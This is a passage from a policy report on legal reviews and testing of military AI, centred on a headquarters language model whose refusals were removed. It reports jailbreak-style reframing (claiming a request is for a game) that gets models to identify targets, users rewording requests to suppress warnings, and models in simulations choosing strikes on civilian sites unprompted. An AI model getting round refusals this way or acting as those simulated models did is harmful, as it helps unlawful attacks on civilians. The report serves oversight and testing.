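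For the headquarters model, this means testing the officer and the model together. Testers could insert wrong targets into a long run of correct ones, at the pace of a real operation, and count how many of the wrong ones the officer approves. They should first tell the officers which mistakes the model tends to make, as the Patriot crews should have been told. If tired officers approve most of the wrong targets, the ministry can't count their approval as an effective safeguard, whatever the operating procedures say.

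### Reviews that stopped or changed a weapon

Defenders of weapons reviews can fairly object that only the failures attract attention. If a lawyer persuades an army not to buy an illegal weapon, the army has little reason to announce that it considered buying it.

Boulanin and Verbruggen describe procedures that would hide successes in this way. Dutch reviewers tell the armed forces early if a weapon is likely to fail review, so that the forces can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. The record may then contain no formal rejection. If a Swedish project doesn't meet the legal requirements, the reviewers encourage the responsible agency to redesign the weapon or limit its use, and the public may see only the improved version.

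There is some evidence that reviews change how forces use weapons. Belgium's commission used studies of how non-lethal weapons affect the body to suggest lawful ways of using them, and recommended guidelines that included safety distances. Dutch reviewers routinely attach conditions, and in 2015 they extensively changed an earlier opinion after reconsidering it. However, no state seems to have publicly named a weapon that its reviewers rejected outright.

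Rejections may also be rare. Germany told Boulanin and Verbruggen that legal grounds alone decide only a few cases, such as when a treaty bans the weapon completely. Secrecy can hide failures as easily as successes. The laser opinion is public, and the M85 and Patriot cases became known because people died or found unexploded bombs, so these cases are weak evidence of how often reviews go wrong. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) observes that even calls for openness have tended to leave out the results of reviews, so neither side has the figures it needs.

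The defence is therefore plausible, but it doesn't answer the problems in the M85 and Patriot cases. A reviewer who has stopped several illegal bullets may still accept a misleading trial report on another weapon. For models that don't refuse, a ministry should at least record every model that it withdraws, restricts or sends back for changes during a review, and why. If a supplier had to restore a refusal because the model helped testers plan an unlawful attack, the next reviewer would know to test for the same fault, even if the public never learned of it.

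## How reviews handle software and updates

A supplier can release a new version of a language model every few weeks, and a ministry can change how its copy behaves by rewriting a paragraph of instructions. Lawyers who review bullets rarely deal with such frequent or easy changes. The nearest precedent is the review of cyber weapons, the software that armed forces use against an enemy's computers.

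### How code came under legal review

In July 2011 the US Air Force (2011) changed its definition of a weapon and began to require legal reviews of "cyber capabilities". According to Brown and Metcalf (2014) in *Easier Said Than Done*, it was the first American service to write rules for such reviews. Both were military lawyers, and Brown was the senior legal adviser at U.S. Cyber Command when the rules came out. The Air Force defined a cyber capability as a device or software intended to disrupt, degrade or destroy an adversary's computer systems, data or activities. It excluded tools meant solely for entering a system to copy data. Brown and Metcalf saw no logic in this exception, because spies and saboteurs often use the same techniques, and an intruder who controls a computer can spy or sabotage.

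The rules now appear in the US Air Force's *The Law of War* (2018), which Davis's *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* described as under revision. They put cyber capabilities in a separate category from weapons, so a program can need a review even if it isn't a weapon. If this category included the headquarters model, it would avoid much of the argument over whether the model is a weapon, a means of warfare or office software. But it covers only software intended to interfere with an adversary's information or systems, and it excludes programs that the department uses inside its own networks. The headquarters model summarises reports and proposes targets on such a network, so an Air Force lawyer would probably never review it. The case for a review would be stronger if staff also used the model to write or run tools against enemy computers.

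The other services don't have to follow the Air Force. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its Law of War Manual, notes that not every cyber capability is a weapon and lets each service decide which ones need review. The U.S. Army reviews a cyber capability only if it is a cyber weapon. The department revised the manual in July 2023 but left the cyber chapter unchanged since December 2016, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*.

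Lawyers in many countries also consult the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an academic study of how international law applies to cyber operations. It binds no state, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Is ‘Cyberwar’ Fought with Weapons?* (2021) points out. Its Rule 110 requires every state to ensure that the cyber means of warfare it acquires or uses comply with the law of armed conflict. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also conduct a formal review. According to CCDCOE, the experts left open whether other states need a formal review or can rely on a legal adviser at the relevant level of command.

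The experts also dealt with updates, which Article 36 does not mention. Their commentary on the rule calls for a new review after a "significant" change, but not after a "minor" one that doesn't affect what the tool does in operations. This account comes from the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), by Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and Nicolò Borgesano of the International Telecommunication Union. The Lieber Institute's comparable manual for AI, the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, was still in preparation in 2026.

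### Describing a program, its effects and its spread

Anyone who asks the US Air Force to review a cyber capability must describe the program, how it finds its target, the kinds of targets forces will use it against, and the effects they reasonably expect. They must include any tests, computer modelling and laboratory studies that support the prediction. The reviewing lawyer then asks the same main questions as for other weapons. The lawyer can leave problems with a particular use to the unit that uses the tool, which must check for them itself.

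Code differs from an artillery shell most in its ability to spread. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. As Brown and Metcalf describe it, Stuxnet copied itself across networks and onto memory sticks, so it could reach computers with no outside connection. On each machine it checked whether the computer controlled a particular kind of centrifuge. If so, it made the centrifuges speed up and slow down until they broke, while the monitoring software showed them running normally. Investigators also found it on many computers outside Iran, where it apparently did no damage.

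Brown and Metcalf separate the part of Stuxnet that spread from the part that did the damage. The spreading part did not distinguish between military and civilian computers, but they argue that it was not an attack because it only delivered the damaging part. The US Department of Defense makes a similar distinction. Its example of an unlawful cyber weapon is a virus programmed to spread and destroy uncontrollably within civilian internet systems. The distinction is legally sound, but it depends on the code staying harmless on every machine except its target. A reviewer would need evidence of that before the code was released. Stuxnet did no obvious harm elsewhere, but that doesn't show that anyone had such evidence beforehand.

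The headquarters model doesn't copy itself between computers. For a reviewer, the closest equivalent to spread is the programs the model can operate and whatever those programs can reach. For example, a model that can send messages can affect anyone who reads and trusts them.

Brown and Metcalf wanted fewer programs to count as weapons, and thought the label should depend on a program's primary purpose. They compare software with the folding shovel that armies issue to infantry. Soldiers learn to fight with it, and an American private won the Medal of Honor partly for killing two enemy soldiers with one in Korea, but nobody reviews each new shovel as a weapon. A supplier could likewise say that a general-purpose model is not primarily a weapon. The comparison fails on one point, because every soldier knows what a shovel will do, but nobody can tell how often a model proposes the wrong building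 as a target without testing the model.

### Software reviews and operational legal reviews

Vestner and Borgesano propose extending two ideas from cyber law to AI: software reviews and operational legal reviews. Cyber specialists suggested both because lawyers disagree about what a cyber weapon is, when an armed conflict has begun and how much Article 36 requires of states. Vestner and Borgesano don't set out a procedure for either. A software review would presumably examine a program whether or not lawyers classify it as a weapon.

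In the operational review that Brown and Metcalf describe, a lawyer considers the proposed target, the tool and the planned techniques together before a cyber operation. They think this final check lets a state safely review fewer tools in advance. In a 2012 speech that the US Department of Defense quotes, the State Department's legal adviser said that the United States already conducted both advance and operational reviews. Germany combines its reviews of cyber tools with operational planning and with the duty to take precautions, and Vestner and Borgesano think this approach could work for AI.

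For the headquarters model, a software review would establish how often a given version proposes wrong targets. An operational review would consider whether the staff may rely on that version in a specific situation, such as an operation in a town where half the street signs are missing. The two reviews complement each other, but the balance between them can't be the same as for cyber weapons. Forces usually build a cyber tool for one operation or target, so a lawyer can review the tool and its use together. Hundreds of people might use the model every day for different jobs, and no lawyer can check each request, so more of the checking has to happen in the software review.

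Vestner and Borgesano suggest that reviews of AI could draw on existing cyber practice. Cyber specialists have standard ways of recording a program's design and performance, and armed forces test tools on closed networks called "cyber ranges". A ministry could build a similar laboratory for AI, although realistic simulations of operations remain hard to make. Vestner and Borgesano also want states to take more care with systems that continue to learn, because nobody can fully predict what such a system will learn.

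### When a change makes a system new

McKee and Colclough note that the American directive on the law of war requires a review of all new or modified weapons. The US Department of War's *DoW Issuances* still lists the 2020 edition. Taken literally, "modified" would include correcting a spelling mistake in a program's menu, so reviewers need some threshold for which changes require a review.

Brown and Metcalf show why the amount of changed code is a poor test of whether an update needs a new review. A rule that requires review when a change affects more than five lines, or one per cent of the program, would be easy to apply, but changing a single line can alter what a program does, while changing a thousand may only tidy it up. If the rule exempts trivial changes, a lawyer has to decide which changes need legal review. The problem is worse for a language model. A brief round of fine-tuning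 can shift millions of weights by tiny amounts with little visible result, while deleting one sentence from the model's instructions may leave it free to propose targets.

A change of function is a better trigger for a new review because it is easy to see, as when a model that summarised reports starts to propose targets. But a model can get worse at the same function, and this trigger would miss that.

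Under most existing rules, whether a change needs a new review depends on its effects. The US Air Force exempts a "minor modification", meaning a change that is needed to deploy, employ, control or recover the software and does "not change the intended effects". In the Army, a change that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the earlier legal opinion. If an update accidentally let a virus spread to hospital computers, the intended effects would be unchanged. The Army's word "anticipated" is safer, provided someone has run the tests needed to anticipate the problem.

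None of these rules requires a new review when performance falls by a set margin, such as a rise of more than one percentage point in the rate of wrong targets. A margin would be more objective, but detecting small changes takes many test cases. If the approved version is wrong 3% of the time, it would make about 15 mistakes in 500 test cases, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 8 to 22. Testers would need roughly 5,300 cases for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%. They would also have to choose what to measure, because a margin set on average military scores could miss a larger loss elsewhere, such as the fall in truthfulness in the abliterated EdgeRunner models.

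The last possible trigger for a new review is a change in the conditions of use. The Air Force requires a review of any weapon "use not reasonably contemplated or authorized by prior legal reviews", though this apparently does not apply to cyber capabilities. CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare* reproduces one government's position that reviewers should consider the specific cyber environment in which forces will probably use a tool. Both approaches cover a case that the other tests miss, in which the software stays the same but the circumstances of its use change.

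### Tyres on tanks

McKee and Colclough's Lieber Institute article describes a case that lawyers and engineers worked through at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of an autonomous weapon no longer recognise them as military targets. The army using the weapon needs a software update, perhaps within hours, and the enemy will then try something else. McKee and Colclough see the same cycle in Ukraine, where each side soon responds to the other's new tactics.

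Armies faced a milder form of this problem before they had AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2016), a research group, reported on an Army regulation that called for faster reprogramming of military software as threats changed, including in weapons that use radio and radar signals. McKee and Colclough raise the legal question of when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

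The updated weapon has the same function (finding tanks) and the same intended effects as before, so the update might count as minor under the Air Force's wording for cyber tools. But a system trained to recognise a tank under a pile of tyres may also classify a farm trailer carrying old tyres as a tank. The update could restore the weapon's success against tanks while making it more dangerous to farmers, and a test that counted only the tanks it found would show an improvement.

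Refusing the update doesn't preserve the old approval either, because the reviewer approved a weapon that recognised tanks at a certain rate, and it no longer does. If it now overlooks the tank and fires at a lorry parked nearby, the original test results are no defence. The sensible course is to rerun the old tests, add some civilian vehicles carrying tyres, and send the update back to the lawyers only if errors against civilians increase. With a prepared image set and a fast test rig, engineers might run the tests in an afternoon.

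### What can change in a language model

A language model in service has more changeable parts than the weapon in the tyres example. Besides its weights and filters, it has system instructions (standing text, sent before each user's request, describing its job), connected tools (programs it can operate) and data, such as the intelligence reports it can search. The ministry's staff can change most of these without the supplier.

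The ministry can sort changes by the response they require. The most serious changes need a full re-review by lawyers and testers. Others need only a repeat of the fixed tests, which engineers run the same way on every version so that they can compare results. The rest need only a dated log entry.

| What changes | Full re-review | Repeat of the fixed tests | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new model, or any change meant to reduce refusals | A minor update to the approved model | Moving the same weights to another server |
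| System instructions | A new kind of task | New wording on how to handle requests | A corrected unit name |
| Filters | Removing a filter that the approval relied on | A change in what a filter blocks | Restoring the approved settings after a fault |
| Connected tools | Access to software that controls weapons | A new version of an approved tool | Withdrawing a tool that plays no part in safety checks |
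| Data | A new kind of source, such as civilians' private messages | Reports from a new region or in a new language | Today's reports from approved sources |

Engineers can apply most of this without asking a lawyer. If a model does badly when the fixed tests are repeated, the change needs a full re-review. The ministry should compare each version with the last one that had a full review, because small losses accumulate. If each of twelve monthly updates lowers a model's accuracy by 1%, each version looks only slightly worse than the one before, but after a year the model has lost more than 11% of its original accuracy.

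A model may need another review even if it hasn't changed. The Air Force's lawyers must watch for changes in international law and notify the offices concerned if a new treaty affects an earlier review. Using the model in a different war, or moving it from trained analysts to thousands of new users, would also justify another review.

### Removing refusals from an approved model

Suppose the ministry had approved the headquarters model with its refusal training intact. Three months later, after complaints from the staff, the supplier abliterates the model and delivers it under the same name. It still does the same jobs for the same people on the same network.

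Removing a model's refusals could pass as a small change under several of the existing tests. The model's function stays the same, and so do its intended effects, since nobody removes refusals in order to kill more civilians. If the Air Force's exemption applied, an official could argue that the change was "necessary to employ" a model that kept refusing lawful requests. The model's average score on military subjects might barely fall. The Army's test is the most likely to catch the change, because a reviewer could argue that a model that no longer refuses to plan unlawful strikes has different anticipated effects. A lawyer who gave the refusals little weight to begin with could disagree.

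The rule should name removing refusal training as a change that always requires a full re-review, because the general wording leaves so much room for argument. The original approval may have counted refusals among the safeguards, the old test results may no longer apply, and the remaining safeguards now have more to stop.

A full re-review can reuse earlier work. The Air Force lets its lawyers adopt the parts of another service's review that they agree with, and a lawyer could reuse the parts of the first file that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as the analysis of which treaties apply. Adding refusals is less serious legally, but reviewers should still repeat the fixed tests, because a model that suddenly refuses to discuss artillery could fail its users in the middle of a battle.

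All this assumes that the ministry knows about the change. When it holds the weights itself, it can check with a hash, a short number calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The reviewers record the hash of the version they approved, and the system loads only that version. This doesn't work for a model on a supplier's cloud, where the ministry depends on a contract that requires advance notice. The General Services Administration allows its contractors seven days to report weakened guardrails, which could be too long, since staff might use the weakened model for a week before anyone in government heard about it. Running a few of the fixed tests every morning would give some protection.

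### How many reviews this would take

Brown and Metcalf warned that if every edit to a cyber tool needed a new review, the military would need a "legion" of lawyers on call, and that software might be obsolete by the time it was approved. No state seems to have published how long its reviews take, so any estimate of the workload depends on assumptions.

Suppose a ministry uses models from four suppliers, and each supplier releases a version every two months. That makes 24 releases a year, or one about every 15 days. Suppose a full re-review takes 40 working days of lawyers' and testers' time, and repeating the fixed tests takes 5. Fully re-reviewing all 24 releases would take 960 days, which is between four and five people working all year. If only 6 releases are new models or have reduced refusals, and the other 18 are minor updates that need only the fixed tests, the total falls to 330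 days, or one and a half people working all year.

Neither figure is large for a defence ministry. Even if each full re-review took three times as long, the ministry would need about 13 people to fully re-review every release, and fewer than 4 if it sorted the releases first. The specialists may be hard to hire, but they would cost little compared with the systems they would check.

The 30-day target that Hegseth set for fielding new models is harder to meet. A team of four could finish a re-review of 40 person-days in ten working days, well within the target. But if three suppliers released new models in the same week, the team would finish the third after six weeks. The ministry could hire a second team, which would often have little to do, or accept that one model will be late. It could also skip some releases, since the law doesn't oblige an army to install every new version. Skipping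 is the cheapest option, except when a release fixes a security fault.

McKee and Colclough propose two ways to speed up the Army's reviews. Legal advisers in field units would do preliminary reviews, and a new board at headquarters would use AI to screen requests and put the urgent ones first. Field lawyers know what the enemy has done recently, which helps with a problem like the tyres, but they are less likely to have the equipment or the thousands of test cases needed to compare two versions of a language model.

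### Approving changes in advance

McKee and Colclough also suggest that headquarters review a base system once and that lawyers in the theatre of war then check modifications to it, which comes close to approving changes in advance. A ministry could go further by writing limits into the original approval and letting updates within those limits go out the same day. For the weapon in the tyres example, engineers might be free to retrain it on newly disguised vehicles as long as it still passed the fixed tests on civilian traffic. For the headquarters model, staff might be free to add reports from new regions but not to connect new tools or reduce refusals.

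The limits can cover only what the reviewers thought of. If a reviewer had never imagined tyres on a tank, the test set would have no farm trailers, and an update could pass every test yet cause the model to mistake trailers for tanks. Engineers who see the same tests each time may also adjust the model to pass them, sometimes without meaning to. It helps to hide part of the test set from them and to add new cases after every surprise in the field.

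Permitted changes can be dangerous in combination. In March the staff might let the headquarters model read messages from outside the network, and in May let it reschedule surveillance drones. Together, these changes might let an enemy move the drones by sending the right message. The fixed tests should therefore run on the whole installation, with all its current tools and data, rather than only on the part that changed.

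The people who decide whether an update falls within the limits will often be the ones who need it most urgently, so somebody outside the unit should read the log and check a sample of their decisions. The advance approval should expire, perhaps after six months, so that the lawyers see the current system even if nobody reports a significant change. Until then, the ministry should keep a working copy of the last fully reviewed version, along with its filters and instructions, so that the staff can go back to it immediately if an update fails.

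## Testing whether an unrefusing model keeps to the law

Some of the fixed tests that a ministry repeats after each update should cover the law of war. For a model with refusal training, testers might send unlawful requests and count how many it declines. The headquarters model would decline almost none because its supplier deliberately removed the refusals, so the score wouldn't show whether its answers help officers stay within the law.

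### What refusals did for legality

Refusal training stops many unlawful requests, at least the blunt ones. For *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 prompts that violate rules on the ICRC's list of customary humanitarian law, such as a request for ways to disguise fighters as civilians. They tested eight models, which declined between 88.8% and 100% of the prompts. But few people who want help with a war crime will describe it so openly, and the models still showed weaknesses when prompts used technical language or asked for computer code.

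Reframing a request can be enough to make a model comply. Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that Vals AI researchers found about half of commercial models identified targets as soon as a user asked, and almost all did once the user said it was for a game.

Refusals can also depend more on the subject than on the law. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 battlefield scenarios adapted from conflicts since 1945. All three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused any scenario from the former Soviet region, although the violence and humanitarian dilemmas were comparable.

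Most of the models that FitzGerald and colleagues tested answered fewer than half of the veterans' legitimate questions. Removing refusals therefore gives up some protection against crude unlawful requests but restores answers to many lawful ones. Whether that is worthwhile for a particular model depends on how often it receives each kind of request and how it responds.

### Four outcomes

| | The model answers | The model declines |
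|---|---|---|
| Lawful request | The soldier gets help, if the answer is right | The soldier goes without help |
| Unlawful request | The model helps someone break the law | The model withholds its help |

A refusal rate counts refusals of lawful and unlawful requests together. Suppose officers send 1,000 requests, of which 20 are unlawful. One model declines exactly those 20. Another declines 20 lawful requests because they mention explosives, and helps with all 20 unlawful ones. Both have a refusal rate of 2%. A model that declined nothing would have the best possible rate, 0%, and would also help with all 20 unlawful requests.

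A buyer who specifies only "minimal refusal rates" can't tell these models apart. The Intercept found nothing in the Pentagon's paperwork describing the kinds of requests the Pentagon wanted models to stop refusing.

Helping with an unlawful request also matters more as models become more capable, because a skilled model is more useful to someone planning a crime. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes testing models on tasks such as working out where people are from fragments of information. On some military and intelligence tasks, models could do what previously only a few highly trained experts could. The tests measured skill, not whether the models kept to the law.

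The table leaves out cases where a lawful request gets an unlawful answer. An officer might ask for the quickest way to cut an enemy's supply line, and the model might suggest bombing a refugee camp beside the road. Testers have to judge what the model recommends as well as whether it answers. They also need to include the relevant facts in each prompt and have lawyers agree on the right answer beforehand, since an attack on a school building may be lawful if enemy troops have turned it into a barracks.

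### ARMOR 2025

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models know the rules that American forces work under. It takes these rules from three sources: the US law of war manual, a Marine Corps training text on the rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers the professional conduct of defence personnel. It sorts the rules into 12 categories, including civilians on the battlefield, treatment of detainees and accurate reporting.

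The team had Claude, GPT and Gemini models turn the rules into multiple-choice questions with three options each. Software removed near-duplicates, and people checked that the source supported each marked answer. This left 519 questions. In one, a unit has found a valuable target, but destroying it would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected civilian harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. The wrong options are that any civilian death rules out the attack and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection.

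Johns and colleagues asked 21 models the questions without giving them worked examples, and counted the correct answers. They counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so a willing but rambling reply could be counted as a refusal. Accuracy in the table is the average across the 12 categories, and guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
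| Gemini 2.0 | 95.4% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 93.1% | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.6% | 7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 88.7% | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 82.4% | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.1% | 0 |

Even the best models got about one in 22 questions wrong. Models did worse on questions about detainees and moral reasoning than on clear-cut rules about when troops may fire. They were better at spotting relevant facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

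Refusals were rare, at 33 in nearly 11,000 replies. Words such as "engage" seemed to trigger some of them, and Qwen refused questions about the law of neutrality. Johns and colleagues write that DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories, but they list only seven refusals by that model, so the breakdown by category is doubtful. The low total doesn't contradict the findings of FitzGerald and colleagues, because they chose questions that models were likely to refuse, while Johns and colleagues deliberately kept violent content out of theirs.

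ARMOR's main limitation for reviewing an unrefusing model is that every question is lawful, so the benchmark covers only the top row of the four-outcome table. A model could know that forces may not attack a hospital, choose the right option every time, and still plan such an attack when an officer asks for one. Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers could use the benchmark to confirm that a model has the "inhibitory controls" needed for lawful conduct. That claim is too strong, because the test includes no unlawful requests for the model to decline.

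The format may also inflate the models' scores. In all three sample questions that Johns and colleagues print, the correct option is the longest, so a model might do well partly by noticing the style of the answers. One of the three concerns an official's duty to reply to queries about a senior officer's financial disclosure, which has little to do with the law of war. The benchmark covers only American rules, and most of the models tested are now old. Johns and colleagues say that a high score shows competence on structured questions, not readiness for autonomous use.

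### When models plan the attack

Li and colleagues asked models to recommend a course of action, which is closer to the headquarters model's work. Three military lawyers turned the legal rules into checklists, and three language models used these to grade the plans. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0% of the points where a legal constraint applied, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied at 31.0%. The small models frequently recommended direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them.

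Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites another 27%. Models that identified the legal constraints tended to comply with them, so many of the failures seem to come from not identifying a legal problem. A ministry may be able to reduce such failures, for example by giving the model an up-to-date register of protected sites.

The grading is a weakness because all three judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the nine models tested, and each came first or second in its size group. The lawyers' checklists limit the room for favouritism but may not remove it.

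In Li and colleagues' figures for nine models, the models that refused more also tended to comply more with the law, with a correlation of about 0.7. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that refusal rates are "completely decoupled" from legal compliance. The correlation is probably due to the small models, which both refused little and knew little law, so it doesn't show that refusals make a model's other answers more lawful. A reviewer should measure refusal and legal compliance separately.

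A ministry that runs a model on its own machines may want to compress it, as engineers often do, by storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per weight to 4, its legal compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. They tried this only on small models, and a large one may lose less. Reviewers should still run the legal tests on the compressed copy that the staff will use.

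*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) looked at longer sequences of decisions. In 90 simulated crises, models played countries that chose three actions per turn for 14 turns. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, including five on civilian targets such as a hospital, and the rest included diplomacy and de-escalation. Without orders from any officer to do so, Gemini-2.5 chose to strike at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%.

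The models also became more destructive as the crises went on. Expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu where about half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The casualty figures are also rough averages from a few past attacks, and the models are old. But the rise over time is a good reason to test a model over a whole simulated shift, because a set of single questions would not reveal it.

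### How much a clean result proves

If a model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability that it handles n test requests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the model passes all n, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A model that answers 519 questions, the number in ARMOR 2025, without a failure could therefore still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined all 322 unlawful prompts that Mavi and colleagues wrote, but its true failure rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 0.9%.

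These rates are too high for a busy headquarters. If its staff made 200 legally sensitive requests a day, a failure rate of 0.6% would mean more than one failure a day. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one roughly every 50 days. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model failed once, they would need about 47,000.

Such numbers are feasible if software runs the tests. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, accept that military AI may need thousands of test cases and suggest simulation as a way to provide them. Judging the replies is harder, since 30,000 replies at two minutes each would take a lawyer 1,000 hours. A second language model could do most of the grading while lawyers checked a sample, but if that model caught only 80% of the failures, the testers would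 need 37,500 clean results instead of 30,000.

The trials must also be independent. Testers could reword each of 519 questions 58 times to get just over 30,000 prompts. But the model may pass or fail most or all versions of a question about surrender, for example, depending on whether it understands the rule. The 30,000 prompts would then provide little more evidence than the original 519 questions.

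A larger problem is that test prompts are not a random sample of use, so the 3/n bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Testers write clear, complete questions about dangers they have thought of, while officers type in shorthand, paste in contradictory reports, and continue conversations for hours. Officers also learn which wording gets them what they want. An enemy can plant misleading reports, and a new front can change the mix of requests overnight.

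A ministry could make its tests more like real use by drawing cases at random from the logs of a large exercise, but rare situations would hardly appear. If 1% of requests involved a protected site, a random sample of 519 would contain about five of them. Testers should therefore add many more such cases and report their failure rate separately. In a single average with thousands of harmless requests, a serious weakness about hospitals would barely change the overall failure rate.

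### What a reviewer should add

If an officer asks an unrefusing model to plan a strike on a building listed in the register of hospitals, the model could still point out the listing, name the relevant rule and suggest checking whether the hospital is still operating. This warning would help an officer who has made a mistake more than a bare refusal would. It would not stop an officer who already knows and doesn't care, so testers should record separately whether the model gave a warning and whether it supplied the unlawful plan.

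Existing models often explain their refusals poorly. OpenAI's o3-mini declined 99% of the unlawful prompts from Mavi and colleagues but gave a reason for only 7.8% of them. When they added a standing instruction about the law, that figure rose to 32.3%, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose from 24.5% to 98.5%. System instructions might therefore make a model warn more reliably. But these models all had refusal training, so a ministry would have to check that the instructions have the same effect after a supplier has removed that training.

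Many of the tests shouldn't mention the law. Tech Policy Press' *Women Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI* describes a benchmark on policies about women in conflict, on which models performed worse when the prompt didn't mention those policies. An officer under pressure is unlikely to remind the model about the Geneva Conventions, so testers need to know which legal problems it identifies unprompted.

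Tests should check whether the model mistakes protected people and objects for military targets, since calling an ambulance a military vehicle could get patients killed. They should also check for the opposite mistake, because a model that called every lorry an ambulance would be useless. In the hard cases, one fact changes the answer. For example, a fighter who was a lawful target in the morning may have surrendered by noon, and a model that relies on the morning's report will still classify him as a target.

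Invented facts need a separate test, because a proposal can be lawful on the facts stated even if those facts are false. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026), in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, gave four commercial models the oral examination that the college gives its senior officers. All four passed, but ChatGPT referred to course material it had never received, and Gemini's answers got worse from the second question onwards. The study used only eight examiners, who knew they were questioning machines, and faults in the voice software may explain part of Gemini's decline. The examiners' follow-up questions still revealed weaknesses that a multiple-choice test would have missed.

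For the headquarters model, testers could require a citation to a report for every claim about a target, then check that the report exists and supports the claim. They should include cases in which the reports don't contain the answer and the correct output is a statement that they don't.

The model should also give the same legal advice on the same facts, however they are worded. *Poli-Bias* (2026) offers a simple test, swapping the countries in a scenario. In one example, a fictional bombing of an apartment building appears once with Saudi Arabia as the attacker and once with Yemen. Both replies began by calling the attack a severe violation, but with Yemen as the attacker the model went on to question the scenario's premise. This is only one example, and the verdict didn't change. A reviewer should worry more if a ministry's model excused its own side's attacks and condemned identical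 ones by the enemy.

Testers should also repeat requests with a senior officer's name attached, a claim that the lawyers have already approved them, or a five-minute deadline. If a model omits its warning in 1% of such attempts, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 100 variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one reply without the warning.

### The officer who approves the output

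In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that tests should cover the whole system in which a model is used, including the data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. A model that does well on a fixed benchmark may do badly when officers have only seconds to judge each of its outputs. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to check a target, and write that the United States credits AI with generating about 1,000 targets a day in Iran.

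Checking 1,000 proposals a day for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one officer could finish in under six hours. A ministry that assigns one officer has in effect decided on 20-second checks. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing made a similar complaint.

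A commander's approval doesn't by itself establish that the commander understood the model's recommendation, as an article from the Lieber Institute points out. Testers can check officers' understanding by asking them afterwards why they approved a target, what the main evidence was and what would have changed their minds. They can also compare officers who use the model with others who do the same work without it. If the officers with the model approve more unlawful targets, the model has made the headquarters worse at following the law, even if the model looks accurate on its own.

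Officers can also trust a model too little, and Browne and Bailey count both errors as part of a system's readiness. Frequent false warnings can erode that trust. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are unlawful, and the model warns about 90% of those and 10% of the lawful ones. Only 18 of its 116 warnings will be justified, and after a week many officers will probably click past them. The review should therefore measure what officers do after a warning, because a model with fewer, more accurate warnings may prevent more unlawful attacks than one that catches almost every unlawful proposal.

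### Whether lawfulness rests with the commander

Some will object that this testing is misdirected, because the law of war places duties on states and people. They would say that a model, like a map, can't commit a war crime, so there is no need to test whether it knows the rule on proportionality. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. On this view, the ministry should train its commanders well and let them treat the model as one source among many.

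The objection is right about responsibility, and it is a useful answer to suppliers who advertise a lawful model. *Collaboration without over reliance* (Bruun and Goussac, 2026) warns that states may rely too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design". But a commander can't use a source sensibly without knowing how often it is wrong and in what way. Officers can't count on learning a language model's faults through use, as they can with a map, because an update can change them.

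The legal standard makes testing more important. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes the standard as what a reasonable commander would do with the information actually or reasonably available at the time. A commander using an untested model might reasonably accept a bad proposal, and civilians could die without the commander having broken the law. But if the ministry has tested the model and found that it often mistakes clinics for command posts, a commander who has seen the result has to check for clinics.

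Shoker and Dorsey argue that states must prove before deployment that their forces can use such a system lawfully. No test can prove this for every situation, but a reviewer can require that commanders receive the measured error rates for the version they are using and a list of the kinds of target on which officers in the trials most often approved the system's mistakes.

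## Testing for loss of control

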